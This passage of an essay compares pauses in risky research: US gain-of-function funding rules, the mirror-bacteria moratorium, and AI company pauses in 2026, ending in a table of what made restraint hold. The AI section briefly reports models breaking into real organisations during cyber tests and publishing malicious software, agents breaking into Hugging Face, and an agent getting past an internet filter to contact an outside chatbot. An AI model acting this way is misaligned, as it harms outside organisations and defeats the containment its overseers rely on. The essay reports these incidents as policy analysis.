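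The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped paying for new research likely to make flu or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It could not stop privately funded work, but it asked those researchers to pause voluntarily.

The funding pause also stopped protective work. MERS doesn't readily infect ordinary mice, so researchers were adapting the virus to mice, making it more dangerous to them, to test drugs and vaccines for people. NIH later exempted ten of the 21 projects the pause had stopped. It also had to decide which projects the pause covered. In 2016 it let a group continue making hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan after accepting the group's argument that the pause didn't cover the work, but it told the group to stop if a hybrid grew much faster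 than the original virus.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for research of this kind. The reviewers later approved new flu projects by Fouchier and Kawaoka, and critics complained that the government had not published its reasons. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another stop to federal funding for such dangerous research until officials had written stricter rules. So the 2014 pause stopped some experiments for three years but did not settle whether scientists should do them.

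### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules have a mirror image, as a left hand does. The proteins in every known organism use left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

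In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and might be impossible to remove from the environment. They called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria and on funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as drugs. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up.

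Mirror bacteria were the easiest of the biological cases in which to hold back, because the scientists thought making one would take at least another decade. No company was losing sales, and few researchers had to abandon a project. Scientists have since disagreed about where research should stop. Some would stop before anyone makes a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, while others fear that such an early limit would block useful chemistry. We don't yet know whether the agreement will last once the work becomes easy.

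### AI companies stop some of their work

Anthropic briefly stopped some of its safety work in 2026. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured and the incidents dated back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

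In this rare case, a company suspended safety work because the work itself was dangerous. But the harm came from tests that went beyond their limits, not from spillover into capabilities, and the obvious remedy was to contain the tests better. Giving up such evaluations permanently would have left Anthropic knowing less about models it continued to develop.

OpenAI mainly held back training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter that should have kept it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it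 would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. This pause also covered some safety work, since researchers need evaluations to find out what a model can do.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so its most capable models were paused for two months at most. The pauses gave its engineers time to fix specific faults, but gave governments and alignment researchers little time to prepare for more powerful AI.

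Some company leaders wanted the whole industry to slow down. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei about the pace and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

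Neither promise obliged a company to train models more slowly. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September didn't either. It covers internal controls and outside auditors and has no legal force. Amodei's proposal still differs from individual withdrawal. If every leading company slowed down together, careful companies would not be leaving the work to careless ones, and alignment researchers could continue at full speed.

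### What made restraint hold?

| Who held back | From what | What backed it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biologists | Two kinds of gene splicing | Pressure from colleagues | About 7 months, then rules |
| 39 flu researchers | Making bird flu more contagious | Their public promise | 1 year |
| US-funded virus researchers | Making flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous | Control of funding | About 3 years, with exemptions |
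| Synthetic biologists | Creating mirror bacteria | Scientific agreement, requests to funders | Since December 2024 |
| MIRI | Publishing most research | The employer's rules | About 5 years or more |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | The company's own decision | 2 weeks |

The 2012 pause in flu research needed few people to cooperate. The researchers who could do the experiments knew one another, and a scientist who broke the promise would have lost the respect of colleagues and perhaps the next grant. MIRI's task was even simpler because it only had to control its own staff. The wider AI safety field has more than a thousand people in universities, charities and competing companies, so an informal promise to keep interpretability results private would be much harder to enforce.

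The US government brought about a longer pause by withholding funding, which did not require researchers to agree. This worked because most American virus research depends on federal grants. Frontier AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so a government can't stop their research by refusing a grant. It could withhold contracts, but a company with enough other customers could continue without them.

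Clear limits also helped. Berg and his colleagues named two kinds of experiment, and a laboratory could easily tell whether it was doing one. The flu rules were vaguer, and NIH had to argue with researchers about which experiments the rules covered. "Alignment work that might advance capabilities" is vaguer still, because nearly any useful result might qualify. A limit on the size of training runs would be much easier to state and check, but it would restrain capabilities work rather than safety research.

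The biologists also knew roughly how their pauses would end. At Asilomar they set conditions for each type of experiment, and Curtiss and others then worked to meet them. Someone who leaves alignment research because it also advances capabilities has no such condition for returning, and their departure leaves one fewer person who could develop the safeguards.

In *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008), Berg concluded from this history that scientists in publicly funded institutions should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. In 1974 hardly anyone was making money from gene splicing, but AI companies now do most frontier research and earn billions from it. A lasting pause would therefore probably need a law that binds all of them.
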